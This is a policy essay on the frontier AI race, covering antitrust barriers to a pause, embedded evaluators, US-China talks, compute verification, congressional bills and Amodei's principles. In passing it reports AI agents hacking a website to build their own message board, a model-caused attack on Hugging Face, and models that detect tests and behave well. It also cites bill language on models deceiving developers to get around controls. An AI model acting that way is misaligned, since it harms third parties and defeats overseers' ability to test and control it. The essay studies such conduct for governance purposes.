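In 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all labs to pause their largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused, as Felstead notes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026). Companies have been more willing to promise precautions that don't slow them down. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on how well they kept promises made to the Biden administration from 2023 onward. The average score was only a little over 50%, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83%. The companies did worst on protecting their models from theft, where 11 scored zero. The scores were based on what companies had disclosed, so a company with good security could score badly if it disclosed little.

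The White House accord of September 2026 is a promise of the same kind. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models during training and use, a separate internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board oversees all three. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it created no legal duties. No foreign government or company signed it, so it does not limit the rivalry with China.

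Companies began carrying out at least one part of the accord within weeks by letting in outside assessors. Many companies took longer to keep their earlier promises. But letting in assessors doesn't threaten any lab's position in the race, and neither does anything else in the accord.

### When the law forbids the bargain

A contract to slow down might be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against their harms. But when competitors agree to limit output, courts usually condemn the agreement without hearing the justification. Felstead warns that a joint pause could look like an agreement of this kind.

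The legal risk of a coordinated pause depends on its design. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a lab stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other labs then pause work on similar models. If each lab decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement to prosecute, but also little assurance that the others will stop. A formal pact gives that assurance but carries the greatest legal risk. A middle option is for each lab to sign a separate contract with the same auditor. Felstead considers this easier to defend, although one lab's failed test would still hold back another lab's product. Notification, monitoring and penalties would all make a pause more reliable, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

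Safety may not be a defence to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected this as an attack on the Sherman Act's basic policy. A court might treat the risk of a catastrophe differently, but a company would have to litigate for years to find out, and could owe three times the damages if it lost.

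Six days after Amodei's September essay, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, alleging an illegal agreement to slow down (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They argue that a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable, but they do not object if a company decides on its own to slow down. The case looks weak if the four leaders only expressed similar opinions in public, but it may discourage the private conversations that would turn those opinions into a plan.

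Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for a waiver before starting them. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would grant an exemption, and the Trump administration dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

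Most antitrust specialists who answered a survey for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a special law exempting cooperation from antitrust rules, but thought guidance from the agencies would help companies cooperate. Although the Chamber is a business lobby, several respondents worried about collusion. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

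Among companies, then, the commitment problem has a domestic cause. Courts could enforce a promise between OpenAI and Anthropic, but making that promise may be illegal under American law. If Congress required every lab to stop at a given level of danger, obeying would not be a conspiracy, and Felstead calls such a requirement the cleanest solution. However, current law explains only why the labs have no pact, because each is still free to slow down alone.

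### Outsiders inside the labs

Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any promise about pace. Until recently, outside testers usually saw a model only when it was almost ready for release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo sells evaluations, so it has an interest in more of them, but the timing of the incident supports its argument.

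Anthropic announced in October that it had given a team from METR access to its internal AI tools. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings. METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess.

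OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements for four assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. They can publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI confirms it or they can establish it independently. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and they can explain how the removals affect their conclusions. METR is examining misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far.

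More than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations have signed a letter on what would make the work of embedded evaluators credible. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks that evaluators keep full editorial control, disclose the terms of their access and accept no payment that depends on their findings. The terms at both labs meet some of these conditions but leave the companies some control over what the public learns.

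These evaluators mostly check whether a model is safe and whether the company's monitoring works. A rival who wanted proof of a slowdown would need different information, such as how much computing power the lab was using for training and how quickly its unreleased models were improving. Anthropic says information about its computing and training data is too commercially sensitive to publish. An evaluator could instead confirm that a lab had stayed within an agreed limit without revealing the figures. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could in principle act as the common auditor that Alaga and Schuett imagined. But neither company has given it that task, and there is no agreed limit for it to check.

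### What Washington and Beijing have put in writing

At a summit in India early in 2026, the American government rejected global governance of AI in favour of what the White House called "real AI sovereignty" (*U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the two governments nonetheless held a first round of talks on AI in September, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails.

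During Xi's state visit to Washington, each government announced a regular dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the subject "Super Intelligence" and China's State Council calls it AI. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) says the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI. A week later, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that the president had turned down calls for closer cooperation. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reported that in mid-November the two governments were still developing the incident channel and also planned to exchange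 methods for testing advanced models.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without going into a definition. The United States had tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting.

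The next day, Treasury Secretary Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). In November 2024, the White House had published a narrower understanding between President Biden and Xi that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

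The two governments have agreed in writing to talk and warn each other, but have set no written limits on what their companies may build. An incident channel is useful because it could stop one country from mistaking the other's runaway AI for an attack. It is also easy to agree on, since neither government gives anything up or gains much by breaking the agreement.

### Why China suspects a trap

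Chinese commentators see American calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert, as saying that a country struggling to stay ahead wants everyone else to slow down. Ma predicts that no company will really do so. The article appeared in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, so it is evidence of the official line rather than of what Chinese leaders privately believe. But the suspicion has some basis, because Amodei, in his proposal for a slowdown, also urged tighter controls on chip exports and a crackdown on distillation by Chinese labs.

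A shared slowdown gives China another reason for doubt because it would prolong China's lag. Suppose that Chinese developers are nine months behind and that both countries halve their speed. Chinese models would then need 18 months to reach today's American level, instead of nine, even though both countries obeyed the same rule. To Chinese officials, this could look much like the ratio that Japanese officers resented.

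If both countries instead agreed not to train models beyond a certain capability, American labs would stop at that ceiling and Chinese labs could catch up. This would lead to parity, as the ABM Treaty's terms did. But the United States would lose its lead, which Amodei and the Trump administration both want to keep. Americans would therefore find the terms that make a deal fair to China the hardest to accept.

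### How inspectors could check a limit on training

Inspectors can look for the many thousands of specialised chips needed to train a frontier model, the buildings that house them, and the large amount of electricity those buildings use.

Rivals could monitor one another by counting AI chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, so inspectors could register each chip at the factory and follow it to a data centre, much as US inspectors watched the gates of the Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk under the INF Treaty. The count would miss smuggled chips, chips sold before the register began and chips from Chinese factories that refused access. Small errors would matter too. If a country had five million AI chips and inspectors lost track of 2%, the missing 100,000 could be enough for a large secret training run.

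Inspectors could also monitor electricity use. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its server and cooling, 100,000 chips use 140 megawatts. Satellite images can show the cooling equipment and substations for a site that size, and grid records would show its consumption. But a developer could spread the chips over several sites. Electricity use also shows how much computing is being done but not its purpose, because a data centre that serves customers needs power too.

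To find out the purpose, inspectors would have to go inside. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips save occasional snapshots of their work, so that inspectors could later check whether it matched what the developer had declared. They would need to check only a sample. If 1% of the chips in a data centre are doing forbidden work and inspectors examine 300 at random, the chance that they miss all of it is

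0.99^300 ≈ 5%

Inspectors can take samples only at sites they know about, and governments would worry that sampling exposed trade or military secrets. Forbidden work has also become harder to define, because a model in reinforcement learning spends much of its time producing answers, which looks a lot like serving customers.

All three methods get weaker as training becomes more efficient. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take 12,500 in two years. These would use 17.5 megawatts, and a secret project could get them if inspectors lost track of 0.25% of the five million chips. The limit on computing power would have to keep falling to have the same effect.

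Inspectors would need to work quickly as well. The *Yamato* took four years to build, while METR finds that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles about every four months. If inspectors took a year to discover a violation, the length of tasks the violator's AI could complete could have doubled three times, making it eight times as long.

For verification purposes, frontier AI training now resembles missiles, because it needs large, visible facilities. As efficiency improves, it may come to resemble the Soviet biological weapons programme, which could be hidden in ordinary-looking buildings. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, similarly describe AI projects as probably easy to observe now but warn that this could change. They want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical and legal means to halt dangerous AI development, before deciding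 whether to use it. They concede that it would be difficult to implement, and a halt might have to last for decades.

### An offer that neither government has made

As far as is publicly known, neither Washington nor Beijing has offered the other a limit on AI training. The diplomacy of 2026 is therefore weak evidence that the lack of a higher authority prevents such a deal, since no known offer has failed because of distrust. Trump's refusals in February and October seem to reflect a preference for winning more than a fear of being cheated.

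A defender of the system-level explanation could reply that governments make no offer because they expect it to fail. Bessent's remark that the Chinese would not pause fits this reply. But governments can be wrong about what a rival will accept. Hughes's list of ships astonished the delegates in 1921, yet they signed a treaty less than three months later.

The system-level explanation is better at predicting what the two governments would agree on. A dialogue, an alert channel and a promise about military decisions all leave each country free to build whatever it likes. A limit on training would have to hold even though each country would be tempted to cheat, and most methods of detecting cheating are still only proposals.

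## What each diagnosis says to do, and what if it is wrong

People who blame the international system want a treaty limiting AI training, which Washington and Beijing would both have to accept. People who blame lab leaders or American politics can begin with measures that a single company or legislature can adopt. Because nobody knows for certain which explanation is right, a measure's value depends on how much good it does if its diagnosis is correct and how much harm it does if it is wrong.

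### Persuading leaders and limiting their control

If the beliefs of a few leaders drive the race, the easiest remedy to try is changing their minds, since anyone can attempt it and it needs no law. But the campaign has to succeed with nearly all of them. If it has a 70% chance of convincing each of four lab heads, and the chances are independent, it has only a 24% chance (0.7^4) of convincing all four. If market competition is the real cause, a chief executive who changes his mind will slow down alone, and a less careful company will take the lead.

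Leaders are more likely to agree if they all see the same evidence, but companies do not always share it. In May 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked a German website and turned it into a message board for one another, according to *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026). The public learned of this in September, when Reuters reported that OpenAI officials had known for weeks. A law could require companies to report such incidents promptly. The first version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill from July 2026, would have sent reports of serious incidents to a new official in the Commerce Department. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) lists among critical safety incidents cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that reveals a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

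Better evidence can also reassure leaders too much. Suppose a leader thinks a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and a test flags 80% of dangerous models but also 10% of safe ones. A flag should raise the leader's estimate to about 47%, and a pass should lower it to about 2%. If half of the dangerous models that the test would have caught detect that they are being tested and behave well, a pass should lower the estimate only to about 7%. A leader who doesn't know this will release the model with more confidence than the test justifies.

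Whistleblower protection helps when a company hides evidence. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees in the autumn, one of whom said the reason was "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". That is one employee's account, but news of it could discourage others from speaking up. California's SB 53, a 2025 AI transparency law, protects some employees who report catastrophic risks, mainly those whose job is to assess or manage such risks. Congress could extend this protection to everyone at a lab. Doing so would expose hidden incidents, but the labs' haste is already public, so whistleblowers can add little if competition is causing the race.

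Staff can also refuse to work on a model, or threaten to leave. OpenAI's employees showed in 2023 how powerful that threat is, although they used it to bring back Altman. The threat works because good researchers are hard to replace, and it will weaken as AI takes over more of their work. Employees who want to use it to slow development may therefore have only a year or two.

Limiting any one person's control over AI addresses the fear that somebody will use it to seize power. A lab could require several people to approve access to its most capable model, and Congress could make rules for autonomous weapons. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei's June 2026 essay, proposes that these weapons be required to respond to court orders, legislation and senior human overseers. Such limits may do nothing to slow AI development. They could even make a slowdown harder, because a chief executive who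 needs the approval of investors or colleagues to release a model may also need it to stop training one.

### Changing the rules companies compete under

If competition between companies drives the race, a rule that binds all of them lets each one be careful without losing customers to the others. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Senator Adam Schiff (2026) makes this case for independent monitors inside the labs, which he argues the law must require at every company.

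Licensing goes further by requiring a company to get the government's approval before it releases a model. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the Trump administration's supposedly voluntary framework already amounts to licensing, even though the president's June order disclaimed it. A statute would be harder to change with a few phone calls than an executive order. But licensing also gives officials a way to punish a company they dislike, which Anthropic has good reason to worry about after its dispute with the Pentagon. Amodei wanted safeguards against political favouritism, and would let the government block a model only over cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control or automated research that could make those dangers worse. If ambitious individuals are the problem, licensing could give one of them, the president, power over every lab.

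Outside testing depends on whether the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, has enough testers to keep up with every frontier release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a testing requirement binds labs only as far as CAISI has the capacity to test. It adds that with about five frontier labs, government testers might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private ones. If each of five labs released four models a year and one team needed six weeks to test each model, CAISI would need three teams. If it also tested one model in training at each lab every month, it would need ten in total. The teams would also have to be good enough to find what the labs' own staff had missed.

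Liability makes a company pay for the harm its models do to others. It works better for accidents like the attack on Hugging Face, where a court could identify the victim and the damage, than for catastrophes too large for any company to pay for. The Institute for Security and Technology considers liability the backstop that gives other obligations consequences, but says the principle still has to be turned into a workable standard. Politicians have found liability laws hard to pass. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that state bills moved away from liability and towards transparency after the fight over California's SB 1047.

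Ownership rules would reduce the pressure on labs to earn a return. A state could let someone other than shareholders enforce a lab's public-benefit duty, or Congress could restore something like the cap on investors' returns that OpenAI gave up. But labs need hundreds of billions of dollars, and investors who expect less profit will provide less money. For people who want a slower race, reducing that funding is part of the aim. If rivalry with China is the cause of the race, however, the government may replace the investors' money with its own.

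Campaign finance reform targets the super PACs and their donors. Congress could require faster disclosure of who pays for political messages, but the Supreme Court held in *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) that Congress cannot ban companies' independent spending on elections. Disclosure would do little harm under any diagnosis, but it would probably achieve little, because the people who persuaded Trump to cancel his signing ceremony did so by telephone, and safety groups also rely on large donors.

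### Three bills in Congress

By December 2026 members of Congress had made three serious proposals to regulate frontier AI. In July Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House, seven weeks after publishing a much longer discussion draft. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called this fast for Congress. Obernolte said the bill would keep the United States "the global leader in AI", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that praised the bill, noted that it would have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

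Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act in the Senate in early December. In the same week, Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released draft text of the SAFE AI Act. Hashim, Irwin and Ford explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that all three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws. The table compares them with the principles for legislation that Amodei published on 30 November.

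| Proposal | Who would test models | What the government could stop | Limit on pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organisations | Dangerous models, but with no binding federal safety standards | None |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Any release it has not approved | None |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models that seem unacceptably dangerous or miss federal standards | CAISI could set limits on how fast capabilities grow |
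| Amodei's principles | Government or licensed third parties, plus embedded evaluators | Releases and internal training | A waiting period and capability thresholds |

The SAFE AI Act draft would do the most about the race itself. Hashim and colleagues note that under it CAISI could require "meaningful human oversight" of AI research, which in effect would let it ban fully automated research. Evaluators would test models before internal use and again before release, which might catch problems like those behind the Hugging Face attack. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

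Its main weakness is delay. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the measures would take 18 months to start. If the length of tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will grow about 23-fold in that time. Even if Congress passed the draft in January 2027, its limits on pace would start in mid-2028, later than Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher.

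The bills also need votes. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in September that consensus was elusive and that Trump remained opposed to regulation. Democrats will control Congress from January, but overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, and Maloy is the SAFE AI draft's only Republican backer. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, Maloy stresses that the draft leaves room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. The White House can act faster without Congress, and its new Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

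### Amodei's principles and regulatory capture

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises what Amodei's five principles would require of companies at or near the frontier:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. The government or licensed testers would examine models and could block both release and internal training.
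3. Outside evaluators would work inside the labs with access like that of employees.
4. Companies would wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.
5. Companies could not train or deploy models beyond certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

The waiting period delays research by less than its length, because researchers can keep using the old model while they wait. If the new model would make research *r* times as fast, a wait of *W* days delays the next model by

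*W* × (1 − 1/*r*)

A 90-day wait delays research by 15 days if the new model speeds it up by a fifth, 45 days if it doubles the speed, and 81 days if it makes research ten times as fast. The rule therefore delays research little when AI contributes little to it, and most when AI is improving itself quickly, which is when critics most want a delay.

If China is racing and ignores the rule, this precaution uses up the American lead. American labs that release two generations of models a year, each delayed by 45 days, would lose about three months of their lead every year. Amodei puts that lead at no more than six to twelve months, so it would last two to four years.

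Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture". One complaint the phrase covers is that heavy rules would keep newcomers out. The waiting period does not fit this complaint well, because it applies only near the frontier and is hardest on whichever company has just built the best model. The capability thresholds fit it better, because a company that reaches a threshold first can sell its model while it works on the required safeguards, and a follower may never get the chance to overtake it.

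The other complaint is that weak rules would protect Anthropic from stronger ones. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He thought it might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model, and that Anthropic had put its business interests first. Six weeks later, Amodei asked for a power to block training and wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed. His critics may have changed his mind, or the elections may have made a weak law impossible to pass. Anthropic's lobbying once a committee starts amending these bills will be better evidence of what it wants than either document.

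Amodei also announced measures that Anthropic is taking on its own. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that makes future models more capable, which is between a sixth and a quarter of the wait he wants the law to impose. It has postponed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model from November until at least January, and paused general releases of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse. Parekh notes that Amodei calls these steps experiments rather than permanent commitments and says no incident caused the delay in training. If so, the delay is better evidence of conviction than the pauses that followed accidents in the summer. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement.

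Karpf accepts that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom and that regulation can change those incentives. He objects to letting the industry regulate itself. The bills in Congress address this objection better than Anthropic's experiments do, because Anthropic can end an experiment at any time.

### Ending the race between states, or managing it

The purpose of a treaty would be to end the race by making it safer to hold back than to speed up. Each government would accept a limit on training because it could check that the other was complying. In the United States, the president would have to negotiate the treaty and 67 senators would have to approve it. Verification methods are still immature. Amodei also opposes stopping or pausing AI development, partly because authoritarian states might build it first.

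If American companies and politics are the real cause, a treaty could still work, because it would require Washington to limit American labs. But those labs would have a strong incentive to lobby senators against ratification. Waiting for China would also give Congress an excuse to postpone domestic rules that it could pass now. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar do not want to wait, and in September they announced a bill to ban superintelligence. An American ban alone might be enough if China is not racing, but if it is, the ban would remove China's strongest competitors.

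Joint development would replace the rivals with a single project. The closest precedent is the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed that an international authority control all dangerous atomic work. The United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were in place, while the Soviet Union would have had to stop developing its own before it had any. The Soviet Union refused. A joint AI project would face the same question of who gives up what first. It would also have no competitor, so if personal ambition is the real cause of the race, control of the project would be an even greater prize than control of any lab today.

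Merging the labs within one country is easier to arrange, since the United States could do it alone. It would end the competition among American companies, but a foreign government might see the merger as preparation for a bid for dominance and respond with its own national project.

Governments that rely on deterrence or export controls accept that the race will continue. If two governments threatened to sabotage each other's AI projects, each would still have a reason to go as far as it could without provoking an attack. To keep the situation stable, both would also have to keep finding new ways into the other's data centres, which would be a second arms race.

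Export controls are meant to keep the United States ahead. They could also make a slowdown possible, since a country with a longer lead can give up more of it, but only if its leaders are willing to do so. Some chips also reach China despite the controls. In early December members of Congress questioned Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, about the diversion of its chips to China through the company Megaspeed. He said he had not known about it, Hashim and colleagues report.

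If China is not trying to build superintelligence first, both policies could give it a reason to try. Threats of sabotage would strengthen officials who want a secret, well-defended state project, and tighter chip controls would strengthen those who see American AI as a weapon against China. The effects of the chip controls so far are too mixed to show that they have pushed China into a race.

### How sure does a government need to be?

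A government has to choose without knowing what its rival will do. Let *p* be the chance that China will race to superintelligence whatever the United States does. Suppose that limiting American labs while China races costs the United States 40, that racing when China would have held back costs 30, and that the right choice costs nothing. Limits then have the lower expected cost if

40*p* < 30 × (1 − *p*)

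which means that *p* must be below about 43%. These costs are invented, but the result depends heavily on whether a government can correct its mistake. If it could detect Chinese racing early and lift its limits, the cost of having been too cautious might fall from 40 to 10. Limits would then be the better choice as long as *p* was below 75%.

A temporary limit could let the United States see how China responds while staying ahead. If American labs worked at half speed for six months while Chinese labs kept their pace, the United States would lose three months of its lead. If it started nine months ahead, it would still be six months ahead. A mistaken decision to race is harder to undo, as the United States found after the missile gap turned out to be imaginary.

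This argument for trying limits first gets weaker as AI takes over AI research. A three-month lead could then mean that one country has a system capable of improving itself and another does not, and the harm from lost time would be closer to 40 than to 10. People who favour limits therefore have a reason to want them early, while a mistake would still do little harm.

### Three measures with a 30% chance each

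Advocates usually promote one measure, but a government could try one at each level. Suppose each measure has a 30% chance of removing the cause it targets, independently of the other two. The chance of stopping the race then depends on how the causes combine.

| How the causes combine | What would stop the race | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| All three are necessary | Any one measure succeeds | 1 − 0.7^3 ≈ 66% |
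| Rivalry between states is necessary, together with either leaders or domestic pressure | The system-level measure succeeds, or both of the others do | 1 − 0.7 × (1 − 0.3^2) ≈ 36% |
| Each is enough alone | All three measures succeed | 0.3^3 ≈ 3% |

The same three measures are more than 20 times as likely to stop the race in the first case as in the last. If each cause is enough on its own to keep the race going, every measure would need a success rate of almost 80% to give even a 50% chance of stopping it. In the middle case, Waltz's view of war applied to AI, improving the system-level measure helps most. Doubling its chance of success from 30% to 60% raises the chance of stopping the race from 36% to 64%, while doubling either of the others raises it only to 43%.

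Real measures would not succeed or fail independently. A serious accident could frighten lab leaders, push Congress to act and persuade Beijing to negotiate, all at the same time. If the three measures always succeeded or failed together, the chance of stopping the race would be 30% in every row. That is worse than 66% but far better than 3%. People who think each cause is sufficient by itself should therefore prepare measures at all three levels in advance, so that governments and companies can adopt them together after such a shock.

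The calculation also treats the race as either on or off. But removing one cause might slow the race even if the other causes keep it going, and a few extra months could be valuable if safety researchers use them well.

### Do any measures help whatever the cause?

Some measures look useful under every diagnosis. The best candidates are incident reporting, outside evaluators, stronger security for models and the technical means to verify a limit. Each can still do harm in some circumstances.

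Incident reporting is the measure that depends least on which diagnosis is right. It gives leaders evidence, makes it harder for a careless company to hide its accidents, and could warn a foreign government that an attack came from a runaway model. But companies may still hide incidents if reporting them leads to a fine. Aviation partly solved this problem in the 1970s with a confidential reporting system run by NASA. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. A similar rule for AI would have to exclude deliberate violations, or labs could use reports to excuse them.

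Outside evaluators also help at every level, since they can correct a leader's optimism, hold competitors to the same standard and perhaps one day confirm to a rival government that a lab has kept its promises. But if they find that two labs are almost equally capable and this becomes known, both labs could take more risks. Publishing safety findings while keeping detailed capability measurements confidential would reduce this danger. A favourable report can also encourage a company to use its model more boldly.

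The leader in the race loses less by slowing down if good security keeps rivals from stealing its work. Security also makes it harder for an insider to take a model. But strict secrecy means fewer people know what a lab is doing, which could help a small group seize power and would make foreign governments more suspicious. Security measures are safest when outside evaluators keep their access.

The means to verify and enforce a limit would be useful whether the limit came from Congress, a pact between companies or a treaty. They would not slow anyone down until somebody decided to use them, so a government could develop them while still unsure what caused the race. But a government that can halt any lab could choose to halt only those that oppose it, so the protections against political favouritism that Amodei asked for would have to cover this power too.
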